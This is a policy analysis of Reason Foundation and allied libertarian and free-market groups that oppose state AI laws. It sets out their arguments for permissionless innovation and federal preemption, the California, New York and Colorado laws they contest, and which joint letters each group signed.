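# Reason Foundation and the free-market groups opposed to restrictive AI laws: arguments, alliances and funding

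## Reason Foundation, its allies and the laws they oppose

Reason Foundation is a libertarian think tank in the United States. It publishes Reason magazine, and its policy staff write studies, commentary and testimony in favour of free markets and limited government. They argue against laws written specifically for artificial intelligence. The Cato Institute, the R Street Institute, the Mercatus Center, the Abundance Institute and Americans for Prosperity take similar positions. These groups form only a loose free-market coalition, since they do not always sign the same letters. They share a default known as permissionless innovation, under which people may build and use a new technology unless someone shows that it does harm.

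They mostly oppose state laws. Congress has passed no general statute on AI, so California, New York, Colorado and other states have written their own. The groups have opposed many of those bills individually, and much of the coalition has also backed federal attempts to override them all.

### Reason Foundation

*Reason* magazine dates from 1968, and in 1970 Robert Poole, Tibor Machan and Manny Klausner bought it from its publisher, Lanny Friedlander, according to Ballotpedia's *Reason Foundation*. The foundation followed in 1978. Poole, an engineer by training, still directs its transportation policy.

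Reason Foundation is a 501(c)(3) organisation, under the section of the tax code that covers charities. It pays no income tax, and its donors can deduct their gifts. In return, it may not support candidates for office and may lobby only within limits. The foundation says its income comes from voluntary contributions from individuals, foundations and corporations, and from sales of its publications.

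Reason Foundation is therefore a single legal entity with both policy staff and journalists. The policy staff publish at reason.org and testify to legislatures. The journalists publish at reason.com, and Reason magazine presents their work as independent journalism. Magazine writers who attack an AI bill speak for themselves, so the foundation's own position has to come from its policy staff.

AI is a small part of what those staff do. Of 18 consecutive items in Reason Foundation's *Testimonies* from February and early March 2026, eight concern technology, and only three of those concern AI: a Washington State bill on companion chatbots, a Maryland bill on election deepfakes, and a federal inquiry about AI in clinical care. Five concern tobacco or nicotine. The foundation became known for its work on highways, privatisation and public pensions, and it was already regularly sending analysts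 to comment on state bills before it took up AI.

The Technology Policy Project does this work and offers public officials free advice. Adrian Moore, the foundation's vice president for policy, wrote its submission on the federal AI action plan with Max Gulker and Richard Sill. Gulker, a senior policy analyst, and Marc Scribner of the transportation staff wrote the foundation's case for a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Sill writes mainly on deepfakes and free speech. Gregory Ferenstein has covered the New York and Colorado laws, while Nicole Shekhovtsova and Caden Rosenbaum have covered chatbots and children's online safety. David Nott was the foundation's president as of 2024. InfluenceWatch, a directory run by the conservative Capital Research Center, describes him as a former president of the Mercatus Center.

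### The allied groups

The Cato Institute, in Washington, is the best-known libertarian think tank. The industrialist Charles Koch, whose foundations and advocacy groups form the core of the Koch network, helped found it in the 1970s. Like Reason, it is libertarian on both social and economic questions, so it disagrees with conservatives on drugs and immigration.

The R Street Institute began in 2012, when staff left the Heartland Institute after Heartland ran a billboard campaign against climate science. It is centre-right and advocates "limited, effective government", a phrase that allows the state a larger role than most libertarians would. It is closer to conservatism than the other think tanks here, though its conservatism is pragmatic.

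The Mercatus Center is a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. Its economists and lawyers work in a free-market, strongly libertarian tradition, and much of their work is about the costs of regulation. Adam Thierer developed the case for permissionless innovation there, most fully in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, which contrasts it with the "precautionary principle" that innovators should first show a technology is safe. Thierer moved to R Street in 2022 and has continued to make the case there, mainly about AI.

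The Abundance Institute, based in Utah, is the newest of the groups and the only one that works solely on emerging technology, mainly AI and energy. It favours free markets but defines itself more by its optimism about technology.

Americans for Prosperity is an advocacy group that Charles and David Koch founded in 2004. It has state chapters, paid organisers and volunteers who knock on doors. It is conservative on taxes and spending and leans libertarian on other issues.

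Americans for Prosperity is also the group built to lobby. As a 501(c)(4) organisation, it may lobby without limit, but its donors get no tax deduction. The think tanks are charities under the same rules as Reason Foundation. A charity that urges legislators to reject a named bill is generally lobbying, but one that answers a committee's written request for technical advice generally is not, so testimony may or may not count as lobbying.

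### What the disputed laws require

Three of the four main laws in dispute concern frontier models, the most capable AI systems, which the statutes identify mainly by the computing power used to train them. The fourth, Colorado's, concerns the use of AI in decisions about people.

California's SB 1047 was the strictest of these measures. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a covered model, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from, for example, a cyberattack. This ban was the main point of dispute because it would have made developers responsible for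 what a model might do as well as for the paperwork.

SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, drops that bar on release. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

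Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act requires every frontier developer to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, covering such things as its intended uses and restrictions. Companies with revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. They must also publish and follow a safety framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A new office in the state's Department of Financial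 Services can write further rules.

The amendments also cut the penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The California figures below come from the comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
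|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers; fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent | 72 hours |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
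| Start date | None | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Colorado's law has changed even more. The 2024 act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination by imposing duties of care, risk management and impact assessment on those who build or use "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring and lending. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which the state Senate had passed by 34 votes to 1. The new law drops the impact assessments and relies on notifying the people affected.

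The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a developer must give its customers documentation of the tool's uses, training data and limits. A business that uses the tool must tell consumers that it does. If the decision goes against a consumer, the business has 30 days to explain the tool's part in it, and the consumer may correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the right to human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before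 facing enforcement.

These duties begin on 1 January 2027, although litigation may interfere. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act, and the attorney general agreed not to pursue violations of that act or its replacement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The state's draft rules of 6 October 2026 nevertheless kept the January date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a grace period of at least twelve months after the final rules appear.

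Ferenstein's commentary on RAISE predates the amendments, so it criticizes a stricter version of the law than the one New York will enforce.

### Federal preemption since 2025

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can displace state rules by statute, and an agency can do so where Congress has given it the power. A moratorium is a blunter form of preemption that bars states from passing or enforcing their own AI laws for a set period, even if no federal rules replace them.

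House Republicans wrote a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill, which the House passed in May 2025. In the Senate, supporters tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and tried to soften it. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Republicans revived the idea within months. In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) reported in November that they were circulating new language, and that one option under discussion was to add it to the annual defence bill. On 26 November, members of Congress wrote to the leaders of both chambers to oppose any such attempt (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025).

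President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The order does not itself cancel any state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has consistently argued that neither a president nor the Federal Trade Commission can do so. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), from the free-market technology policy group TechFreedom, similarly concludes that, in practice, preemption would need a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of government involved.

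On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. The same month Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the vote to strike the moratorium, released a draft that would override some state AI laws, as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, a first step toward a bipartisan deal. Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use or deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption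 of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would "federalize". Most of Colorado's law would presumably have survived, since it governs use. In exchange for preemption, which the 2025 moratorium had offered nothing for, the draft would have required large developers to publish risk frameworks and set penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the bill's safety requirements.

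Colorado's approach faced a separate threat from the Federal Trade Commission. On 1 July, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where they conflict.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It went to committee. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

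Then the Democrats won the November elections. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and any stricter state law stands. The earlier version would have blocked stricter state laws in the areas it covered. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised bill.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two more bills that had joined it by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The coalition now faces three federal proposals that go well beyond SB 53 or RAISE and would not preempt stronger state laws.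 Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and sponsors on every side will have to start again under Democratic majorities.

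## What the groups argue in their own publications

### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) argues that the makers of a new technology should not need officials' approval to release it unless someone makes "a compelling case" that it will bring serious harm. He would have society deal with other problems if and when they appear. His disagreement with the precautionary principle is about who bears the burden of proof. This matters most when little is known, because whoever bears the burden then tends to lose.

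Thierer puts the burden on regulators mainly because people learn by trying things. A rule that prevents failures also stops people from learning from them, and nobody can count the products that were never made. In *Why Innovation Matters and How to Get More of It*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, Thierer (2022) calls these the "unseen costs" of precaution. He also thinks people adapt to new technology better than critics expect, through social norms, education and ordinary lawsuits. In Reason magazine's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, one of his Mercatus colleagues quotes him as saying that a strict precautionary rule would have banned planes, trains and cars.

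The principle has an exception that matters a great deal for AI. Thierer does not object to government restrictions on uranium and bazookas. He accepts "at least a light version" of precaution where a new technology threatens harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he calls this an "anti-catastrophe principle". He adds that precaution makes sense when harm is highly probable, but generally not when harm is improbable or its timing is unclear.

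A pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but people disagree about how likely it is and how soon it might happen. A one in a hundred chance over the next decade would mean an enormous expected loss, yet the harm would fail Thierer's test because it would be neither probable nor immediate. He would turn to benefit-cost analysis, but that needs the same disputed probability. There is a fairly good case for disclosure laws on his own terms, since they produce evidence about the danger without making anyone ask permission.

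### Reason Foundation's case for a moratorium

Max Gulker and Marc Scribner applied this presumption to state legislatures in Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation*. They wrote it in 2025, after the Senate struck the moratorium from the budget bill.

The groups write that AI has no "single finish line" and that firms and entrepreneurs will find uses for it that nobody can plan. They conclude that a premature law does more damage than an outdated one, because it steers developers toward what the legislature had in mind, and nobody finds out what they would have built otherwise.

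This argument is strong against a law that prescribes how to design a model, but much weaker against the California and New York frontier laws. As Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) explain in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, both laws let companies choose their own safety methods and then require them to follow those methods. The legislatures have therefore had to guess very little. And if nobody can foresee what future models will do, nobody can be sure that waiting is safe. Gulker and Scribner add that people now use the word "AI" for algorithmic tools that are decades old. That is a fair complaint about broad laws on automated decisions, but the frontier laws use computing power to define which models they cover.

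Gulker and Scribner also argue that existing law already covers the harms, since rules on discrimination, child safety and housing apply to AI too. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, supports the point with a statement from the Massachusetts attorney general's office that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI. The argument is reasonable for a landlord who uses biased screening software, because a rejected tenant can sue and other landlords will take note. But the tenant has to know that software played a part, and Colorado's notice requirement is meant to ensure that.

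Catastrophic risk is the hard case for relying on existing law, which mostly acts after the harm. A lawsuit cannot undo a mass-casualty attack, and the developer may not have enough money to pay the damages, so the threat of being sued deters less than it should. The legal scholar Peter Salib is sceptical of AI regulation in general but makes an exception here. In *Why do believers in AI regulation so often oppose targeted AI legislation?*, he is puzzled by writers who agree that AI could cause disasters and that targeted rules are needed, but oppose the actual bills. His latest example is Kevin Frazier, now a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, who opposed the RAISE Act.

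The moratorium would also have limited what states could do after a harm. It exempted "generally applicable" laws, but R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* concluded that it would probably cover state laws imposing civil liability specifically on AI systems. In that case, a state that found ordinary negligence law inadequate could not have written a better rule just for AI. Thierer replies in R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that states could still pass new rules as long as they were technology-neutral.

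The foundation also makes a constitutional argument. Because data crosses state borders, Gulker and Scribner count virtually all economic activity involving AI as interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under federal authority. Otherwise, they warn, a state as large as California could in effect regulate the whole country.

Frazier and Thierer developed this argument in a 2026 article published by the R Street Institute, using two Supreme Court cases. In 2023 the court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept below the state's standards. Farmers could raise some pigs for California and the rest however they liked. In 1981 the court had struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks, which got in the way of a national transport network. Frazier and Thierer think AI is more like the trucks. They argue that even the richest laboratory cannot afford to train a model to two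 standards, and that a change made for one state may alter how the model behaves everywhere.

That argument would be persuasive if states were dictating how to train models, but a company can send documents and incident reports to California and New York without retraining anything. The commerce power also establishes only that Congress may act, not that it should remove state rules without replacing them. Congress did something similar in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. But as the Institute for Law & AI points out, that act left the vast majority of state laws about aeroplanes alone, and by then governments had been regulating air travel for decades. The moratorium was far broader and applied to a much newer technology.

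Gulker and Scribner think it "all but impossible" that 50 state legislatures will show restraint at once. Raw counts from Frazier and Thierer support this view: states considered more than 1,200 AI-related proposals in 2025 and passed more than 180 of them.

Frontier models are the main exception. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that New York had copied much of California's text, including its definition of catastrophic risk. They concluded in February 2026 that developers were not yet facing the extra burden that supporters of preemption had predicted. The similarity may reflect lobbying rather than restraint. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that technology lobbyists had negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's, arguing that industry needed uniform state rules. The two laws also still differ. According to Davis Wright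 Tremaine, large developers must file a disclosure statement in New York and help pay for the new state office, which has much broader power to write rules than California gave its agency. New York's rules could diverge from California's again.

*Reason* magazine's *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move* also warns of a regulatory maze that only the largest laboratories can get through. Both frontier laws reserve their heaviest duties for large companies, so the warning better fits laws like Colorado's, under which an ordinary employer or lender may have to comply.

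### Overriding the states

Libertarians usually defend state autonomy as a check on federal power, so it is odd that they are asking Congress to stop the 50 state legislatures from regulating AI.

In May 2025, Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees* that the moratorium probably conflicted with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. This argument is legally doubtful because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and Hester and Marcus expected the moratorium's defenders to say so. Their practical complaint is harder to answer. Twenty states had passed laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, and by Hester and Marcus's reading, Congress would have blocked all of them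 without offering an alternative.

Gulker and Scribner say that a moratorium is in keeping with "the basic principles of federalism". The groups argue that a state's right to govern itself covers only rules whose effects stay within its borders. Thierer told Congress that the "laboratories of the states" ideal fails when one or two large states set a standard that companies everywhere have to meet. In *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*, a Reason magazine article that quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, Nicastro (2025) likewise argues that federalism works best when state experiments stay contained. Nicastro notes that some people saw the moratorium's defeat as a win for federalism, but the article's title strongly suggests disagreement with them.

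The spillover argument applies to rules about building models, which people use everywhere, but hardly applies to rules about local uses, such as a Denver landlord's screening software. Gulker and Scribner begin by defending a moratorium on laws about the "design and performance of AI models", but the laws they then criticize include ones on housing, hiring and election images. Thierer separates the two kinds of rules more carefully and would leave the use of AI in policing, schools and elections to the states.

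### Reason Foundation on the RAISE Act

Gregory Ferenstein wrote Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* after both chambers passed the bill in June 2025 and before the governor signed it. The bill would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Ferenstein mainly objects that the legislature did not define "unreasonable risk" and gave no examples, metrics or probability threshold. He argues that elected legislators would therefore have left the bill's most important question, which models were too dangerous, to the attorney general.

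Ferenstein is right that the bill doesn't define "unreasonable risk". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed, defines fourteen other terms. But he overstates the attorney general's power. The attorney general could only bring a civil action, so a court would have decided whether a risk was unreasonable. Courts regularly apply standards of reasonableness in negligence cases, where they have many earlier cases to draw on. They have almost none for frontier models, so a developer facing a $10 million penalty would still have had to guess which risks a court would find unreasonable. Governor Hochul made a similar complaint about a lack of specificity.

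Ferenstein also quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, an AI company that has supported regulation, who called some of the key definitions "overly broad/unclear". Ferenstein reads this as a warning that enforcement might extend to smaller developers. That seems unlikely, because the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the bill, examines a similar claim about 9,000 startups and concludes that none of them would have had to do anything.

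The article is less reliable on details, several of which do not match the bill that passed. The first column below gives Ferenstein's account, and the second gives the bill as introduced, from the New York State Senate.

| | Ferenstein's account | As introduced | As passed | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 100 million | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Or damage of | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
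| Highest penalty | $5 million to $15 million | 5% of computing cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly check | Independent review | Outside audit | Developer's own review | Developer's own review |

The figure of 100 million people appears to be a mistake for 100, perhaps from confusion with the $100 million spending threshold. It doesn't help the foundation's argument, because it makes the bill look far laxer than it was. The penalties and the independent review probably come from the bill as introduced, since 5% and 15% of $100 million are $5 million and $15 million. Legislators removed the review before passing the bill, but anyone relying on the article would have thought it was still there.

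Hochul then negotiated further changes with the sponsors. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, these removed the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk, narrowed incident reporting and lowered the fines. Axios adds that the sponsors won some stronger reporting requirements in return. Ferenstein's main objection therefore no longer applies to the law. His broader worry about executive power applies somewhat more than before, because the bill he criticised gave no agency the power to write rules, and the amended act lets the Department of Financial Services adopt them "as needed".

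### Energy permits and rail inspection

Some of the foundation's AI work deals with subjects other than safety laws for models. When the White House asked which federal rules were holding AI back, Richard Sill, Scribner and Caden Rosenbaum responded in October 2025 with Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2025). One of their two examples was the environmental review that federal law requires before major projects. They blame it for years of delay to the power plants, including small nuclear reactors, that data centres need.

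The other was railway track, which federal rules require a person to inspect by eye at set intervals. Under waivers, railways tested sensors on trains in normal service and fed the data to AI models that help plan maintenance. Defects fell from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles of inspected track, and main-line derailments caused by the track fell from eleven a year to three. Unlike the case for a moratorium, this example includes measurements. But they are before-and-after figures from the railways' own pilots, and the derailments are few, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from the sensors.

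The example also complicates the claim that existing law is good enough for AI, because an old rule fits a new technology badly and regulators would have to rewrite it. Scribner, who worked on both documents, could answer that the remedy is to loosen an existing rule rather than add a new one.

### Where the groups differ

The groups differ most clearly on transparency. Gulker and Scribner cite transparency rules for large developers as an example of unfairly singling out AI. They write that comprehensive legislation may prove desirable one day, "but that day has not arrived". Thierer, testifying for R Street in September 2025, told Congress that it could consider new federal transparency requirements or "tailored liability rules". In 2026 Frazier and Thierer described the California and New York laws as "more moderate" than earlier versions and proposed that Congress "federalize those standards".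 They object mainly to the two states setting rules for the whole country. Under their plan a frontier developer would probably still have to publish much of what it publishes now, while Gulker and Scribner would require nothing specific to AI for now.

They differ on catastrophic risk in much the same way. Thierer wants Congress to override state rules on frontier models and to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, more money and authority to oversee the models' safety. He says state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence for the job. Frazier (2025), in *Kevin Frazier Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, also treats frontier models as a matter of national security. Both positions fit the exception in *Permissionless Innovation*, because Thierer and Frazier accept that the danger is serious enough for some public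 body to watch. Gulker and Scribner do not use the exception, and they describe the problems that state bills address as "guesses".

The groups are closer together on liability. They prefer general laws that apply after someone has been harmed. The main exception is Thierer, who is open to a special federal rule. Mercatus has contributed more to the theory than to the details. Thierer's 2022 brief recommends courts, property rights and light-touch regulation, but does not divide responsibility between the federal government and the states. Frazier's 2026 article is only partial evidence of the Abundance Institute's position, because it carries a notice that the opinions are the writers' own.

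The Cato Institute raises civil-liberties concerns that would apply even to a single federal rule. Responding to the White House's 2026 framework, it welcomed leaving decisions about children's use of AI to parents. But it was wary of the proposed age checks, which it said could threaten the privacy and speech of all users, and it saw reason to doubt that any age check can protect privacy.

The June 2026 draft of a federal AI bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan divided development from use roughly where Thierer had proposed nine months earlier, and would have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that developers would face audits by organisations that the center licensed, and that some in the industry objected. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, kept requirements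 for model cards and risk-management frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Someone who agreed with Thierer could have accepted much of this and argued about the audits, while a supporter of Gulker and Scribner's position would have had to decide whether relief from state laws was worth a federal law of the kind they had called premature.

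## What they sign and testify for together

Reason Foundation shares most of these arguments with its allies but does not appear on their best-known joint documents. Between August 2024 and March 2026, critics of AI regulation wrote three letters against state bills and two to Congress, and the Senate Commerce Committee published two lists of groups that backed its proposals. At least one of the six groups appears on each of the seven documents, but Reason Foundation and the Mercatus Center appear on none.

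### The seven documents

R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) has eight signatures, of which only R Street's is from the six groups. Late that year, 24 people signed R Street's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI* to protest a draft Texas law that they compared to Colorado's. Adam Thierer signed for R Street and two others for Americans for Prosperity. Nine signers then opposed New York's RAISE Act in R Street's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. One was Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy, though according to a footnote he named the institute only to identify himself.

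In June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* named 41 backers of the moratorium on state AI laws. The committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* names 25 backers of Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for waivers from federal rules while they test AI products.

On 28 January 2026, 43 signers asked Congress to temporarily override some state laws, in Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Americans for Prosperity led the effort, according to Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*. On 24 March, 32 signers urged Congress to adopt the White House's new legislative framework, in a letter that Independent Women (2026) published.

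| Document | Names | Reason Foundation | Mercatus | Cato | R Street | Abundance | Americans for Prosperity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 letter, August 2024 | 8 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Texas letter, late 2024 | 24 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act letter, 2025 | 9 | No | No | No | Yes | Chilson, personally | No |
| Moratorium list, June 2025 | 41 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
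| SANDBOX Act list, 2025 | 25 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Letter to Congress, January 2026 | 43 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Letter to Congress, March 2026 | 32 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The two Senate lists are weaker evidence than the letters because committee staff compiled them and nobody signed them. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release for the moratorium list, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, quotes some of the statements behind it. The list names the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, but the release quotes only one of its scholars, Will Rinehart. Cato may also have been listed because of one scholar's statement. It appears on none of the other six documents, so there is little evidence that it campaigns with the other groups.

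The signatory counts also make the coalition look larger than it is. Of the 32 people who signed in March, 28 represented groups that had signed in January, and two came from the same group, Advancing American Freedom. The January signatories include the LIBRE Initiative and Concerned Veterans for America, which belong to the Koch network along with Americans for Prosperity.

### Trade associations among the signers

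NetChoice appears on six of the seven documents, more than any other group and one more than Americans for Prosperity. NetChoice (2026) describes itself as "a trade association of leading internet businesses". The Consumer Technology Association appears on the moratorium list and both 2026 letters. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) signed the RAISE letter and the January letter. Its head, Matt Schruers, leads the industry side of the preemption fight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

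Industry was most prominent in the letters against the two frontier-model bills. Five of the nine signatures on the RAISE letter came from industry associations. Chamber of Progress, which signed the SB 1047 letter, called it a "tech industry letter" in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). R Street and TechFreedom signed both letters.

The Senate lists also include companies. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed the moratorium, and Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz backed the SANDBOX Act. Industries that mostly use AI rather than build it, including landlords, retailers and meat packers, also supported the moratorium. Their support makes sense because the moratorium would have covered laws like Colorado's as well as those on frontier models.

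No trade association signed the Texas letter. Its signers came from advocacy groups and think tanks, many of them state-level, and they argued that the draft would favour "Big Tech" over small firms. So the free-market groups can organise without industry, at least when they are opposing a broad law on automated decisions.

R Street also signs with groups that usually oppose it on technology policy. EFF, a digital-rights group, lists it beside the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Knowledge on a letter against the NO FAKES Act, which would create an intellectual property right over people's likenesses. R Street seems to pick its partners bill by bill, and on AI regulation they are often trade associations.

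### What a missing signature can show

No joint letter on AI signed by Reason Foundation has come to light. In September 2025 the Abundance Institute and R Street joined a letter against the CHAT Act, a Senate bill that would require users of companion chatbots to verify their age. R Street Institute's *Tech-backed think tanks join on letter opposing Senate chatbot bill* does not name Reason Foundation among the signers. Reason Foundation is also missing from ITIF's *Coalition Letter Opposing the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026), which concerns antitrust rules for large platforms. R Street signed that letter, and Chilson signed it in a personal capacity.

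The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, drew opposition from industry, civil society and organised labour, the Washington Examiner reported. Progressive opponents objected in a joint letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), whose signers liked parts of the draft but called its limits on state law "the heart of this proposal". Reason Foundation is not known to have signed any letter for or against the draft. Later that month a coalition opposed an attempt to attach two child-safety bills to a federal AI proposal, according to Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Coalition Warns KOSA and ASAA Would Endanger Privacy and Enable Censorship* (2026). Reason Foundation had already criticised one of the bills, the App Store Accountability Act, on similar privacy and free-speech grounds.

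These absences are not evidence of disagreement. Reason Foundation is not on the moratorium list, yet Gulker and Scribner argued for a moratorium in its name. They did so only after the Senate vote, so the foundation may have had no position when the committee was collecting names. R Street is also missing from the list, even though Thierer defended the moratorium. Groups that sign joint letters also write alone, as R Street did when it asked Virginia's governor to veto an AI bill (R Street Institute, 2025).

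Timing may explain some of the gaps, since the March letter is dated only four days after the White House published the framework it praises. R Street was one of 15 groups that signed in January but not in March. The others included CCIA and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which are unlikely to have turned against preemption in two months.

Reason Foundation may also have had substantive reasons for not signing. The January signers wanted time for Congress to write a "comprehensive, durable national approach", which Gulker and Scribner considered premature. The March signers wanted Congress to adopt the president's framework, which included age checks for children's use of AI. In *The Senate’s GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, Reason Foundation objects to mandatory identity checks for chatbot users. To sign in either month, it would have had to accept something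 it disagreed with. But other groups with similar worries, including the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, signed anyway, so these objections cannot be the whole explanation.

Tax law is not a good explanation either. R Street is a charity too, and it signs.

Habit is the most likely reason the foundation's name is missing from the joint letters. It does not appear to have published any policy on such letters, but its technology staff submit a great deal under their own names. *Caden Rosenbaum*, the foundation's staff page for its managing director of technology policy, lists work on bills in eight states. Because the foundation offers officials free advice, it may also prefer to be seen as an adviser rather than a member of a campaign. Mercatus, as a university research centre, may have a similar preference. A refused invitation to sign would be much better evidence of independence than a missing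 signature, but only someone inside either organisation could say whether that happened.

### The right to compute in New Hampshire

Groups can also support the same bill without signing anything together. In January 2026, Reason Foundation, NetChoice and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of state legislators and businesses that drafts model laws, each wrote to a New Hampshire House committee in favour of HB 1124. The bill would have created a right to compute, a legal right to own and use computing resources. All three submissions are dated 29 January, the day of the hearing, so the shared date is not evidence that they coordinated.

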